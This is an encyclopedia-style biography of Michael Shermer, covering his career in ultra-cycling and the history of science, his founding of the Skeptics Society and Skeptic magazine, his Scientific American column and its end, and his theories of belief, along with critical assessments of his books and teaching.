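# Michael Shermer: historian of science, founder of the Skeptics Society and podcaster

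## How did Michael Shermer become a historian of science and found the Skeptics Society?

Michael Shermer (born September 8, 1954, in Los Angeles) is an American historian of science and science writer. He co-founded the Skeptics Society, a nonprofit that examines paranormal and fringe-scientific claims, and has published its quarterly magazine, *Skeptic*, since 1992. He wrote a monthly column for *Scientific American* from 2001 to 2019. He also hosts a podcast and teaches a course on critical thinking at Chapman University in California.

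Scientific skepticism is the practice of testing extraordinary claims against evidence and withholding belief until the evidence is good enough. Shermer told The Vindicator, for *Once a Christian, editor leads group of skeptics*, that it "is just science". Skeptics usually apply it to pseudoscience, claims presented as science that lack its evidence or methods. In *Fighting the Peril of Silly Science* (1996), he gave the Los Angeles Times the example of health-product sellers who cite "double-blind studies" to claim that seaweed extract cures cancer. The burden of proof lies with whoever makes the claim. Shermer told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a 2017 profile that Skeptic reprinted, that he would accept Bigfoot if somebody showed him a body instead of a blurry photograph.

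Bigfoot is easy to classify as unscientific, but some subjects are harder. Philosophers call the difficulty of separating science from its imitations the demarcation problem, and Karl Popper's well-known answer was that a scientific theory must be open to a test that could prove it false. In *Science and the Psychology of Beliefs*, an interview with the online magazine Edge, Shermer (2001) pointed out that string theory has never faced such a test and probably cannot. He put consciousness research and hypnosis in the same gray area. He said he spent so much time on fringe beliefs because sorting them out teaches people how science works.

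### From theology to the history of science

Shermer converted to evangelical Christianity in his last year of high school. He then enrolled at Pepperdine University, a Church of Christ institution in Malibu, intending to become a professor of theology. Shermer (2009) recalls in *How I Became a Libertarian* that he gave up this plan partly because a doctorate in theology required Hebrew, Greek, Latin and Aramaic, and he struggled even with Spanish. His advisers also warned him that universities were hiring few theologians. He switched to psychology, where he discovered that he was better with data than with syllogisms, and received his BA in 1976.

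He went on to study experimental psychology at California State University, Fullerton, and earned an MA in 1978. By then he had lost his faith. He told the Chicago journalist Charlie Meyerson that this was a slow process, driven by his immersion in science (Meyerson, 1998, *A Skeptic Speaks*). In the 2017 profile he singled out one event. His college girlfriend had been paralyzed in an accident, and he prayed for her recovery, but nothing happened. The two accounts are compatible, since he called the accident the "final straw", which implies there were earlier ones.

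After two years of training rats to press bars, Shermer no longer wanted to do it for a living. Through a listing at the campus careers office, he became a writer at *Bicycle Dealer Showcase*, a trade magazine. His first assignment was a press conference for John Marino, who had just broken the record for cycling across the United States. Shermer entered a race that weekend. At the end of 1981 he left the magazine to race full time, supporting himself with sponsorship and by teaching evening psychology classes at Glendale College, a two-year college near Los Angeles. In 1982 he, Marino and others founded the 3,000-mile contest now called the Race Across America.

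Shermer traces his skepticism to cycling and, according to the Society for Psychical Research, a British body that studies paranormal claims, dates it to August 6, 1983. He was riding that year's Race Across America, and by his own account he had spent years trying acupuncture, chiropractic, deep-tissue massage, negative ions and "pyramid power", the belief that pyramid shapes concentrate a beneficial energy. A nutritionist with a PhD from an unaccredited school had supervised his training. On the long climb to Loveland Pass in Colorado, he stopped making excuses for all of it. According to Lumia's profile for the sport's hall of fame, *With ultra-cycling you REALLY get to go places*, he was 35 minutes behind the leader on that climb and dropped out after 2,060 miles.

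One rider's bad race is poor evidence about acupuncture, and as an editor, Shermer would presumably reject it from a believer, but it helps explain his motives. He had tried these things himself, in good faith and somewhat to his detriment, before he wrote about the people who sell them. The exact date is probably partly storytelling, though, since he told Meyerson that he became a skeptic gradually, as he tried New Age remedies in the late 1970s and early 1980s. He gave part of the credit to James Randi, a stage magician who exposed psychics and faith healers.

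Shermer was out of work after his master's degree, in 1978, and raced professionally from 1979 to 1989. His own account and the hall of fame's record both contradict some profiles, including one in the *Wall Street Journal*, which had him earning his doctorate and failing to find a professorship before he went to the cycling magazine. Shermer says that he decided in 1987 to give up competition and finish his graduate studies, although he entered one more transcontinental race two years later. He had lost interest in psychology by then and chose the history of science. Claremont Graduate University (2014) confirms that he received his PhD in 1991, when it was still called Claremont Graduate School.

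He then began teaching as an adjunct at Occidental College in Los Angeles, where his subject was the history of science. He kept his libertarian politics to himself on campus, and on weekends he helped teach seminars on free-market economics at a private institute.

### Alfred Russel Wallace and the heretic personality

According to Closer to Truth, a television series on science and philosophy, Shermer's dissertation was titled *Heretic-Scientist: Alfred Russel Wallace and the Evolution of Man*, with a further subtitle about how historical change happens. Wallace (1823–1913) was a British naturalist who grew up poor, had seven years of schooling and paid for his expeditions by selling the specimens he collected. In February 1858, feverish with malaria in the Malay Archipelago, he remembered Thomas Malthus's argument that populations grow faster than their food supply. He concluded that only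 the best-adapted individuals would survive, and that new varieties would therefore replace old ones. He wrote this up in two nights and posted it to Charles Darwin, who had been working on the same theory for twenty years. Darwin's friends Charles Lyell and Joseph Hooker presented papers by both men to the Linnean Society of London that July.

Within a decade Wallace had decided that natural selection could not have produced the human mind, and that unseen spirits had guided human evolution. Darwin wrote to him in 1869 that he hoped Wallace had not murdered "your own and my child". Wallace also trusted mediums, and the description of *In Darwin's Shadow* on Michael Shermer's official site lists his other causes, including land nationalization, women's suffrage and a campaign against vaccination. Shermer wanted to know how the same man could discover natural selection and then exempt humans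 from it. He turned the dissertation into *In Darwin's Shadow*, which Oxford University Press published in 2002.

Wallace arrived at spiritualism partly by applying natural selection more strictly than Darwin did. Shermer calls him a hyperselectionist, someone who holds that every trait must have an adaptive purpose. In an interview with Edge, Shermer said that a human living in the wild would need a brain of perhaps 800 cubic centimeters, which he gave as about the size of a large gorilla's, but that people have brains of about 1,500. Wallace reasoned that if natural selection builds only what is useful, something else must have built the rest, and he concluded that it was an intelligent designer.

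That does not explain why Wallace believed the mediums, so Shermer turned to personality. He asked ten experts to rate Wallace from one to ten on the five traits that psychologists commonly use to describe character. *From the Periphery of the History of Science*, a review by Anker (2003), gives the averages: the 90th percentile for agreeableness, the 86th for openness to experience, the 84th for conscientiousness, the 58th for extraversion and the 22nd for neuroticism. Shermer concluded that Wallace had a "heretic personality". In his view, Wallace's openness drew him to radical ideas, his agreeableness made him too trusting to see through the people who promoted them, and his calm temperament let him put up with his colleagues' scorn.

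Shermer combined all this in what he calls the Historical Matrix Model, in which several causes affect one another. Wallace's beliefs led him to look for evidence, and what he found influenced his beliefs in turn. The model also includes social circumstances, but Shermer thinks personality usually matters more.

According to accounts of Shermer's earlier book, *The Borderlands of Science* (2001), he rated Wallace himself, placing him at the 99th percentile for agreeableness. The 2002 biography, *In Darwin's Shadow*, uses the panel's scores. Anker describes the ten panelists as historians of science. One of them was Frank Sulloway, a psychologist and historian whose research on revolutionary scientists had inspired the exercise. Sulloway later reviewed the biography for the *New York Review of Books* and disclosed his part in the ratings in the review, which Shermer's official site reprints.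 His praise for the psychological approach is therefore not independent. Even he judged that most of the book was traditional biography, with techniques borrowed from science.

Other reviewers liked the biography better than the method. Anker called it beautifully written but could not connect its few new findings to the numbers. He also saw a conflict between the narrative and the scores, because Shermer describes Wallace's "horror" at losing some species from his Amazon expedition, yet Wallace scored in the bottom quarter for neuroticism. Shermer argues at length that historians should test hypotheses, but Anker found no such test in the book. Lindley, reviewing *In Darwin's Shadow* for the *Wilson Quarterly*, complained that Shermer seems to think he has reached objective truth once he has attached a number to something. Still, Lindley preferred the book's attention to one man's psychology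 to academic historians' habit of explaining scientists by social forces alone.

A more serious problem with the ratings is that the raters already knew how Wallace's life turned out. If an expert scored him high on openness partly because he went to séances, that score can't explain why he went. To avoid this circularity, Shermer would have needed evidence about Wallace's character from before he took up spiritualism, or raters who did not know what he did later.

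*In Darwin's Shadow* is stronger where Shermer works as an ordinary historian, especially on the charge that Darwin stole from Wallace. Two earlier writers, Arnold Brackman and John Langdon Brooks, had argued that Darwin received Wallace's essay some weeks before June 18, 1858, the date he is thought to have told Lyell about it. That would have given him time to take from it the principle of divergence, which explains how one species splits into several. The original letter is lost, so nobody can prove when it arrived. But Shermer shows that Darwin had listed divergence in the contents of his unfinished book in March 1857, and had explained it to the American botanist Asa Gray that September, five months before Wallace had his idea. Shermer adds that a thief would have destroyed the essay instead of passing it on. This point is weaker, since Wallace was alive and could have asked what had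 happened to it. The dates are hard to explain away, however, and both Lindley and Manning (2008), in a review of the book for the National Center for Science Education, accepted Shermer's conclusion that Darwin was innocent. In reaching that conclusion, Shermer borrows the skeptics' maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

### The Skeptics Society and its magazine

By the time Shermer finished his doctorate, Los Angeles had lost its main skeptics' group, the Southern California Skeptics. The group had 1,800 members when the Los Angeles Times covered it in the 1980s in *Without a Doubt, Skeptics Put On a Show*. It met at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in Pasadena, and once laid hot coals on the sports field there so that members could walk across them and learn that firewalking needs no special powers. Shermer had gone to some of the meetings, but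 he didn't know about the group's internal troubles until the fall of 1991, when the artist Pat Linse contacted him about his article on creationism and the Supreme Court.

*All Our Yesterdays*, Shermer's tribute to Linse in Skeptic, describes their meeting. Over three hours she told him how the group had fallen apart the year before because of what he calls the "personal shenanigans" of its organizer. He doesn't name the organizer or give details. Al Seckel had led the group, and Lippard (2015), in *Al Seckel exposed*, reports that the journalist Mark Oppenheimer later published a long exposé of him.

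Shermer and Linse decided to revive the group, and then to make it national and give it a magazine. Shermer knew something about magazine production from the bicycle trade press and from *Ultra Cycling*, which he had created. Linse had made posters and advertising art for Hollywood. Shermer wanted to call the magazine *The Rational Skeptic*, but Linse cut it to *Skeptic* because people would shorten it anyway. She became art director and helped him choose and edit the articles. He came to think people underrated her because she was shy and he was the public face.

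The role of Kim Ziel Shermer, his wife at the time, is less clear. Some reference works call her a co-founder, while others say she assisted. In his tribute, Shermer credits the idea only to Linse and himself. In 1996 the Los Angeles Times reported that three people, accompanied by a dog named Darwin, were producing the magazine in a garage in Altadena, near Pasadena. It also reported that the Shermers and Linse had walked over hot coals there to make the same point about physics as the old group.

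Sources disagree on whether the Society began in 1991 or 1992. Shermer and Linse planned it in late 1991. Shermer recounts in *James Randi & the Skeptical Movement* that they went public on March 22, 1992, when Randi lectured at Caltech on "A Report from the Paranormal Trenches". Shermer dates the founding to 1992. The first issue of *Skeptic* is dated spring 1992 and must have come out slightly after the lecture. Linse had drawn Randi for the cover, but when the writer Isaac Asimov died that April, just before publication, she replaced the drawing with a portrait of Asimov.

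The founders worked out of Shermer's garage for five years, answering the phone and stuffing envelopes themselves until they could afford staff. Television crews who came to film could not believe that this was the headquarters. Then a wealthy supporter bought Shermer's house and donated it to the Society, which by then was a tax-exempt charity. The Society converted the house into an office.

Randi's talk began a series of monthly lectures at Caltech that ran through 2015, after which a podcast replaced it. Speakers usually lectured on Sunday afternoons in a campus hall, on subjects such as "Quantum Quackery". According to one Skeptics Society price list, members and Caltech staff paid $10 at the door and the general public paid $15, to cover expenses.

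Shermer told Meyerson that an issue of the magazine in 1998 had about 112 pages. Most of them were a special section on one theme, with articles for and against. Past themes included recovered memories of childhood abuse, race and IQ, Holocaust denial, and doubts that HIV causes AIDS. The rest was news, book reviews, an interview with a scientist and many letters, some of them long rebuttals from specialists. In 2000 the editors added *Junior Skeptic*, a children's section that ended after Linse died in 2021.

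*Skeptic*'s pro-and-con format differs somewhat from the image of skeptics as people who simply debunk. It suits a subject like recovered memory, where psychologists were divided and innocent people had gone to prison. The format is much harder to justify for Holocaust denial, because historians agree that the Holocaust happened and a debate can make it look as if they don't. Shermer told Meyerson that he liked to let people have their say, and that he justified this to himself as collecting data on why they believe such things.

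Shermer reached a larger audience by co-producing and co-hosting *Exploring the Unknown*, a 13-hour television series on paranormal claims for the Fox Family cable channel. Most sources date it to 1999, though Lumia gives 2000.

Figures for the Society's reach need care because writers mix up its members with the buyers and subscribers of its magazine. According to a 2001 Edge interview, the magazine's circulation started at 1,000 in 1992 and grew to about 40,000. The *Los Angeles Times* reported 25,000 buyers per issue in 1996. In 2017 the *Wall Street Journal* called the Society a "50,000-member group", but that number probably also refers to circulation. The true membership is likely to be smaller, since buying a copy at a newsstand doesn't make someone a member. Shermer told Edge that he would like half a million readers, but admitted that this was a bit of a reach.

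## What did he argue in his Scientific American column and his books?

Shermer reached far more readers through his column in *Scientific American*, a popular-science magazine, than through *Skeptic*. The column, also called "Skeptic", ran for 214 consecutive months, from April 2001 to January 2019. He used it to try out ideas that he later expanded in his books, including his theory of why people hold false beliefs.

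### The column

Each column filled about a page. Shermer usually opened with a news story or several examples, asked what explained them, and turned to a researcher's book or a few studies for the answer. He began one column in October 2018 with a list of thirteen famous people who had died by suicide, then discussed a book by the psychologist Jesse Bering. He also wrote about abortion, Malthus, the last words of death-row inmates, and facilitated communication, a discredited method meant to help autistic people type.

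Shermer's one-page Scientific American column had enough space to debunk a bad idea but little room for contrary evidence. In 2016, for example, he suggested that violence might explain the remains of *Homo naledi*, an extinct human species found deep in a South African cave. Specialists objected, and he had to publish a separate reply.

Shermer (2001) based his first column, *Colorful Pebbles & Darwin's Dictum*, on an 1861 letter in which Darwin mocked the idea that geologists should observe and never theorize. Darwin wrote that an observation is useful only if it counts for or against some view. Shermer's example was the fossil hunters Louis and Mary Leakey, who searched for human ancestors in Africa because Darwin had argued that humans are closely related to the great apes, which live there. Shermer granted that scientists can't escape their biases, but he thought science corrects itself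 because somebody else will catch the mistakes they miss.

His last column, *Stein's Law and Science's Mission* (2019), proposed a "scientific humanism" that would base a moral system on the study of what most conscious creatures want. He argued that social scientists were bound to discover that people everywhere seek freedom, much as Copernicus was bound to find that the earth goes around the sun. The goal was "protopia", the writer Kevin Kelly's word for a future that gets slightly better each year without ever becoming perfect.

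But knowing what people want does not establish what they ought to have. One of Shermer's examples was the finding that capital punishment does not reduce homicide. Someone who thinks murderers deserve to die could accept that finding and still support executions. The historian Richard Weikart published a critique of the column, and the Skeptics Society published Shermer's response the same month.

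### How the column ended

Shermer had hoped to match the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who wrote 300 consecutive columns for *Natural History*. His explanation for falling short has changed over time. In his last column, he attributed it to a redesign of *Scientific American*, which he called necessary, and thanked his editors. On December 31, 2018, in Skeptic's *Dr. Michael Shermer — Ask Me Anything # 2*, he told listeners that other contributors were also losing their columns, including the technology writer David Pogue.

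Almost three years later, he gave a less friendly account in his November 2021 essay *Scientific American Goes Woke*. He criticized several of the magazine's recent articles on race and gender, recalled a leftward drift "creeping into the editorial process" for his final columns, and described two disputes.

The first concerned his November 2018 column on what he calls the fallacy of excluded exceptions, noticing the cases that fit a pattern and ignoring those that don't. His main example was the "curse" said to strike actors in horror films. He also wanted to challenge the belief that sexually abused children grow up to be abusers, since most do not, and most abusive parents were not abused themselves. The editor refused to suggest that such abuse was "less of a problem than most people imagine", in a reply quoted in *Michael Shermer documents the decline and fall of Scientific American*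 (2021) on Why Evolution Is True, the blog of the biologist Jerry Coyne, who sympathizes with Shermer. Shermer replied that he had not suggested this, but agreed to find other examples.

Neither of them raised the statistical problem with the example, but a reader of Coyne's blog did. Suppose that 100 children are abused and 900 are not, and that 40 of the first group and 50 of the second become abusive parents. Most of the abused children do not become abusers, and most of the abusers were never abused. Yet the risk is 40% for the abused children and under 6% for the others. Shermer's exceptions refute the claim that abused children always become abusers, but they don't show that abuse makes no difference, which can only be judged by comparing the two rates.

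The second dispute was over a draft about tribalism. James Meigs reports in City Journal's *Unscientific American* that Shermer wrote that discrimination had declined, though more progress was needed, and that intersectional theory, which analyzes overlapping group identities, inverted Martin Luther King's dream of a color-blind society. The editor objected that saying "everything is wonderful and everyone should stop whining" would not work. Meigs, who is also sympathetic to Shermer, says the magazine killed the column and terminated his contract. The description of *The Skeptic* (2022), an interview for the podcast Banished, also says the magazine let him go "abruptly" in December 2018, after the relationship soured.

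The science journalist John Horgan, a critic of Shermer who also used to write for *Scientific American*, agrees that the magazine fired him but doubts the reason. He says Mariette DiChristina, the editor in chief at the time, made the decision. Horgan (2025), in *Scientific American and the Anti-Woke Bros*, assumes that she thought Shermer a "predictable hack" who recycled other people's ideas. This is a guess, and Horgan plainly dislikes Shermer. *Scientific American* does not appear to have explained its decision in public.

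The redesign and the quarrels may both have contributed to the end of Shermer's contract. The magazine brought in new columnists, including Wade Roush, who announced in Soonish's *Check Out "Ventures," My New Column at Scientific American* that his column had started in February 2019, the month after Shermer's last. Editors who redesign a magazine have to choose which writers to keep, and the two recent disputes probably counted against Shermer. But the editor's published objections are to the two drafts and don't prove why the contract ended.

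The timing also makes it harder to blame the later magazine's politics. The articles Shermer attacked in his essay date from 2021, after Laura Helmuth took over as editor in chief in April 2020. In Quillette's *Michael Shermer on Watching 'Scientific American' Go Woke* (2022), Shermer said he didn't think DiChristina would have tolerated them.

### Patternicity and agenticity

Shermer's theory of belief starts from the fact that animals learn by association. An animal that notices when one event regularly precedes another can find food or avoid danger. In *Patternicity*, his December 2008 column, he argued that the brain has no "Baloney Detection Network" to separate real connections from coincidences. People therefore see a face on Mars, or think they hear the dead in radio static.

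Shermer used the word "patternicity" for the tendency to find meaningful patterns in meaningless noise. By June 2011 the Skeptics Society had widened the definition to include patterns found in meaningful noise. The wider definition fits the theory better, because the same habit produces both superstition and knowledge.

Patternicity can go wrong in two ways. A Type I error is believing something false, such as mistaking the wind for a predator, and a Type II error is rejecting something true, such as mistaking a predator for the wind. Because the first wastes a little energy while the second may be fatal, Shermer concluded that natural selection favored animals that assume most patterns are real.

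How strong the conclusion is depends on the numbers. Suppose that a rustle in the grass is a predator with probability p, that a false alarm costs 1 and that a miss costs 100. Assuming a predator has an average cost of 1 − p, because the animal wastes its effort only when nothing is there. Ignoring the rustle has an average cost of 100p. It pays to assume a predator when

100p > 1 − p,

which means whenever p exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. An animal that follows this rule may be wrong 98 times in 100 and still be better off.

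Shermer's column gives nearly the same condition, pb > c, where b is the benefit of a belief if it is true and c is the cost of holding it. With b = 100 and c = 1, the threshold is exactly 1%. It differs slightly because his formula includes the cost of running away even when there is a predator.

In words, however, he made the stronger claim that selection favors patternicity *whenever* a false alarm does less harm than a miss. This leaves out the probability that the threat is real. If only one rustle in 1,000 is a predator, running every time does about ten times as much harm on average as staying, even though a miss is still a hundred times worse than a false alarm. Shermer answered that animals are poor at estimating such probabilities. But in one of his own examples, predators avoid harmless snakes that look like a poisonous species only where the poisonous species is common, which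 suggests that some animals respond to the odds fairly well.

He took that example from the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko, whose model of superstition appeared online in September 2008 and in print the following year. Foster and Kokko start from pb > c, then add the animal's past experience and other cues, such as wind in the trees. An animal that cannot work out a separate probability for every cue has to group some of them together. If one cue in the group signals danger often enough, the animal can do better by reacting to them all. In their model, superstition therefore comes partly from a limited ability to tell causes apart, as well as from one kind of mistake doing more harm than the other.

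Shermer wrote that Foster and Kokko had tested his theory. That overstates the evidence for it, because a mathematical model can show that selection could produce superstition under certain assumptions, but not that human superstition arose this way. The model also describes behavior rather than belief. Another example it covers is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims toward a useless chemical that resembles a useful one, though it presumably has no beliefs. People, by contrast, can hold superstitions privately without ever acting on them, as *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* points out.

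Jumpiness alone did not explain religion, so Shermer (2009), in *Agenticity*, asked why people believe in souls, gods, demons, aliens and government conspirators. Humans know that others have desires and intentions, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Shermer argued that people extend this to the patterns they find and suppose that unseen beings with intentions cause them. Someone who takes the rustle for a predator rather than the wind is already assuming a cause with intentions.

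Agenticity was a new word for an older idea. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie had explained religion in a similar way in 1993, and the psychologist Justin Barrett later proposed that humans have an overactive device for detecting agents.

The predator argument helps explain why false beliefs are so common. It explains much less well why one person believes in ghosts and her brother does not, since both inherited the same kind of brain. It also can't explain on its own why people see the Virgin Mary on a grilled-cheese sandwich, since they must already have heard of her.

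*Behavior and illusions* reports an experiment in which superstitious behavior was short-lived or declined in participants who worked alone, but social exposure helped to keep it going. The sessions were short, so the result is only suggestive, but it casts some doubt on the claim that the brain has nothing to correct false patterns. It also suggests that other people can help sustain an error. Shermer himself added a social explanation of religion to the evolutionary one in a 2009 post on Skepticblog.

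A false alarm, or Type I error, can also be fatal if it leads a patient to give up effective medicine. Shermer once devoted a column to the actor Charlie Sheen, who had tried a bogus cure for HIV.

### Books on strange beliefs and conspiracies

Shermer had already described the two kinds of error in the introduction to *Why People Believe Weird Things* (1997), his best-known early book. It covers psychics, alien abduction, creationism, Holocaust denial and the novelist Ayn Rand's followers, whom he compared to a cult. He insisted that believers are "intelligent but misinformed". In a chapter he added to a later edition, he argued that clever people are especially good at defending beliefs they reached for poor reasons.

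He turned that observation into a general theory in *The Believing Brain* (2011). He argued that people form beliefs first, under the influence of emotion, family and culture, and find reasons for them afterward. They then notice evidence that fits their beliefs and explain away the rest, which makes the beliefs feel better supported than they are. Shermer accepts that this applies to skeptics too. His remedy is science, because its methods make people test their beliefs in ways that could show them to be false.

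The writer Joseph Bottum thought that Shermer trusted science too much as a remedy. In his review for *Commonweal*, a Catholic magazine, he wrote that science emerges from the book as "a full-blown ideology", applied to every puzzle in the world. The literary critic Eugene Goodheart made a similar complaint in 2017 about *Skeptic* (2016), a collection of 75 of the columns. He found Shermer a "vivid and lucid" writer but thought that he confused skepticism with scientism, the view that science can answer every important question. Shermer had in effect responded to this charge in a 2002 column, "The Shamans of Scientism", in which he adopted the word as a compliment and used it to mean a worldview that looks for natural explanations of everything and relies on evidence and reason. His response doesn't address the objection that some questions, including moral ones, may need more than evidence.

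*Conspiracy* (2022) applies the theory to otherwise rational people. Shermer argues that a conspiracy theory often stands in for something else the believer distrusts, such as a political party or the government, and that professing it can show loyalty to one's group. He also thinks suspicion is partly reasonable. Conspirators killed Abraham Lincoln, and Richard Nixon's aides covered up the Watergate burglary, so it may be safer to assume the worst.

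This argument resembles the one about the rustle in the grass and has the same weakness. Whether suspicion is worthwhile depends on how often such theories are true and how much harm a false alarm does. In 2016, for example, a man who wrongly believed that a Washington pizzeria was holding children captive went there and fired a rifle inside.

In his latest book, *Truth: What It Is, How to Find It, and Why It Still Matters* (2026), Shermer argues that some things are true whatever anyone believes, and that people can discover them by reasoning and testing. He discussed the same subject with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson in StarTalk's *Finally…The Truth with Michael Shermer*. They talked about fallibilism, the principle that you might be wrong about anything and so have to keep checking, and about Carl Sagan's story of a man who claims to have a dragon in his garage. The dragon is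 invisible, it floats and its fire gives off no heat, so every test fails to detect it. Sagan asked how such a dragon differs from no dragon at all.

### History, religion and morals

Shermer and the historian Alex Grobman wrote *Denying History* (2000), about people who claim that the Holocaust never happened. They met several deniers and answered their claims in detail. Their main argument is that letters, speeches, photographs, testimony, the camps themselves and population figures all point to the same conclusion, so a mistake in one document or one witness's account doesn't discredit the rest of the evidence. They concluded that free speech is the best way to deal with false history. The book is a better place to answer deniers than a pro-and-con section in a magazine, because the historians can weigh the claims as they report them.

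Shermer's position on religion has been less consistent. In *Why Darwin Matters* (2006) he attacked intelligent design, the claim that living things show the work of a designer, and argued that conservatives and Christians can and should accept evolution. He also wrote that science cannot invalidate religion. But in a 2002 column he had presented the claim that God had no part in human evolution as the standard scientific theory. Eugenie Scott, an anthropologist who led the campaign against creationism in American schools, objected in 2006 that science makes no claim about God either way. In 2012 Shermer joined the physicist Lawrence Krauss in a public debate to argue that science refutes God, which is hard to reconcile with *Why Darwin Matters*.

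*The Mind of the Market* (2007) uses evolution to explain how people trade, cooperate and make foolish decisions about money. Several academics reviewed it critically. Robert Carroll, a philosopher and fellow skeptic, wrote that Shermer had been "blinded by his libertarianism" and seduced by evolutionary psychology into using it to explain everything, including ethics and economics. Goodheart likewise thought that Shermer's politics had influenced his defense of evolution.

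In *The Moral Arc* (2015), Shermer argued that science and reason have been the main causes of moral progress since the Enlightenment. He judges progress by the survival and flourishing of sentient beings, those that can feel and suffer, and says people have gradually extended moral concern to more of them. Witch hunts are his clearest case. People who believed that witches caused disease and ruined harvests had a reason to kill them, and that reason disappeared once they understood the real causes. The argument is less convincing for slavery, because slaveholders profited whatever they believed about the facts, and many abolitionists opposed slavery on religious grounds.

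### Changing his mind about the climate

Shermer has rejected the idea that his side of politics has a special problem with science. In his 2013 column *The Liberals' War on Science*, he wrote that moderate liberals and moderate conservatives accept science about equally, and he blamed extremists in both camps. Global warming tests Carroll's charge more directly, because the usual remedies involve taxes and regulation, which libertarians tend to oppose.

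For years Shermer doubted the mainstream view of climate change. In 2001 he organized a debate at Caltech on *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, a book by the Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg, and was annoyed when environmental groups refused to take part. In his June 2006 column, "The Flipping Point", he wrote that the accumulated evidence had made his doubts untenable. He credited a lecture by Al Gore, the former vice president, and several popular books on climate and the collapse of societies with changing his mind.

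To his credit, he changed his mind publicly and against his political leanings, but he did so late. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had concluded in 2001 that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. In Shermer's own terms, he had spent five years making a Type II error. It is a little odd that a politician's lecture helped persuade him when the scientific reports had not, although his theory of belief would predict something like this.

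Shermer also changed his view on gun control. He had owned guns for most of his life, kept a .357 Magnum for protection for 25 years, and opposed most restrictions. By 2013 he had concluded from the figures on homicides, suicides and accidental shootings that some modest controls might be necessary, though he still supports the right to keep a gun to protect one's family.

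## What has he done as a university teacher and podcaster?

Shermer kept teaching, mostly as an adjunct or a fellow, while he wrote his columns and books. After Occidental College, he became a senior research fellow at Claremont Graduate University in 2007. He then began teaching undergraduates at Chapman University in Orange, California, where he could design his own course.

Shermer's job at Chapman came out of a debate there with Deepak Chopra, an advocate of alternative medicine, on March 31, 2011. In *How to Learn to Think Like a Scientist (Without Being a Geek)*, Shermer (2012) recalls that Daniele Struppa, a mathematician who was then Chapman's chancellor, read his biography backstage, saw that he was an adjunct at Claremont and suggested he become one at Chapman too. Struppa told him he could teach freshmen anything he wanted. Shermer's CV dates the appointment to 2010, but 2011 is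 more likely, because he wrote this account fifteen months after the debate and describes teaching the class in fall 2011.

Chapman later made him a Presidential Fellow, a title the university does not seem to have defined publicly. The contents pages of Chapman's *Faculty Manual* list sections on professors, instructors, trustee professors and endowed chairs, but none on Presidential Fellows. The directory in its *Presidential Fellows* includes the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Nadia Murad, the paleontologist Jack Horner and the dancer Ido Tadmor. The title looks like an honor for prominent people and specialists, separate from the academic ranks, though some fellows also teach.

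It is unclear whether Shermer still holds the title. Skeptic's *About The Michael Shermer Show* still listed him with it in November 2025. In June 2026, Chapman's directory put the total at 17 fellows but named only 14, and he was not among those named.

### Skepticism 101

Shermer first taught his course, Skepticism 101, to 35 freshmen for almost three hours every Tuesday over 15 weeks. According to his syllabus, *Skepticism 101*, the early weeks covered creationism, Holocaust denial, UFOs and the paranormal. Students then studied the psychology of belief, including patternicity and agenticity, and finished with religion, morality, economics and how science works.

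Exams counted for only 30% of the grade. Another 30% came from a group experiment testing a paranormal or other extraordinary claim. Students wrote a paper about it (20%), then showed the class a YouTube video of the test and took questions (10%). Each student also gave an 18-minute TED-style talk or joined a two-against-two debate (20%), and wrote a 700-word newspaper opinion piece (10%). Participation made up the last 10%.

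Shermer and his teaching assistant, Claremont graduate student Anondah Saide, scored the work independently and averaged their scores. The talk he remembered best was by a student explaining the evolution of beauty, who showed a photograph of a famous comedian as an example of ugliness. The women in the class harshly criticized the student during the question period.

Shermer taught the course because knowing science does not seem to protect people from strange beliefs. He cited a 2009 Harris poll of 2,303 American adults, in which 72% believed in angels and 45% in Darwin's theory of evolution. He also cited a 2002 article in *Skeptic* that found no link between students' knowledge of scientific facts and their skepticism about pseudoscience. He concluded that teachers should explain how science works as well as what it has discovered. In support, he pointed to a National Science Foundation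 survey in which 53% of people who had taken many science and math courses understood the scientific process, compared with 17% of those who had taken few.

The survey suggests that people who study more science understand its methods better, but it doesn't show that this understanding makes anyone less likely to believe in ghosts. Shermer could have begun to test this by asking his students what they believed before and after the course, but his account of the term includes no such figures. He describes most of them as already skeptical of the paranormal, so there may not have been much belief to reduce.

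Shermer told students that he wanted to teach them how to think about their beliefs, "not what to think about them". If they asked why they should believe him, he said they shouldn't. His reading list was less open, since two of the five books were his own and the other three were by fellow skeptics Carl Sagan, Stuart Vyse and Richard Wiseman. The stated thesis of the course was his own theory that people form beliefs first and find reasons for them afterward. Students could argue back in the talks and debates, and a few spoke in favor of God or the paranormal, but a book by an intelligent believer would have given them more to argue with.

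Saide organized a free online collection of syllabuses, lectures and student projects for other teachers, which the Skeptics Society opened in June 2012. Shermer also recorded the course for a wider audience as *Skepticism 101*, an 18-lecture series from The Great Courses. A more recent version on Peterson Academy, an online school associated with the psychologist Jordan Peterson, has eight lectures totaling nearly nine and a half hours.

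The course is different at Peterson Academy, which charges $299 a year, has no accreditation and makes all its quizzes optional. At Chapman, Shermer wanted students to practice skepticism as well as read about it, and the group experiment was the best example of that. Peterson Academy students can still test a psychic or a horoscope on their own, but nobody will grade the result.

### From Science Salon to The Michael Shermer Show

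Shermer's podcast began as *Science Salon*, the successor to the Skeptics Society's monthly lectures at Caltech. His CV lists 2015 as its first year, which fits the episode numbers if the podcast started slowly. MyPodcastData dates episode 51 to January 30, 2019, so a launch in late 2015 would mean about 16 episodes a year. The podcast may also have started in early 2016, since the CV seems to be off by a year about Chapman.

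In January 2021, starting with episode 150, Shermer's podcast *Science Salon* became *The Michael Shermer Show*. Skeptic's *The Science Salon Podcast Has a New Name!* explained that people stumbled over the word "salon", and that most missed the reference to the salons of the Enlightenment, where hosts invited writers and philosophers to talk. It also said that Shermer wanted to cover subjects most people don't think of as science, such as history, philosophy, politics, economics, race and gender. Each episode was still a long conversation, usually tied to a guest's new book or idea.

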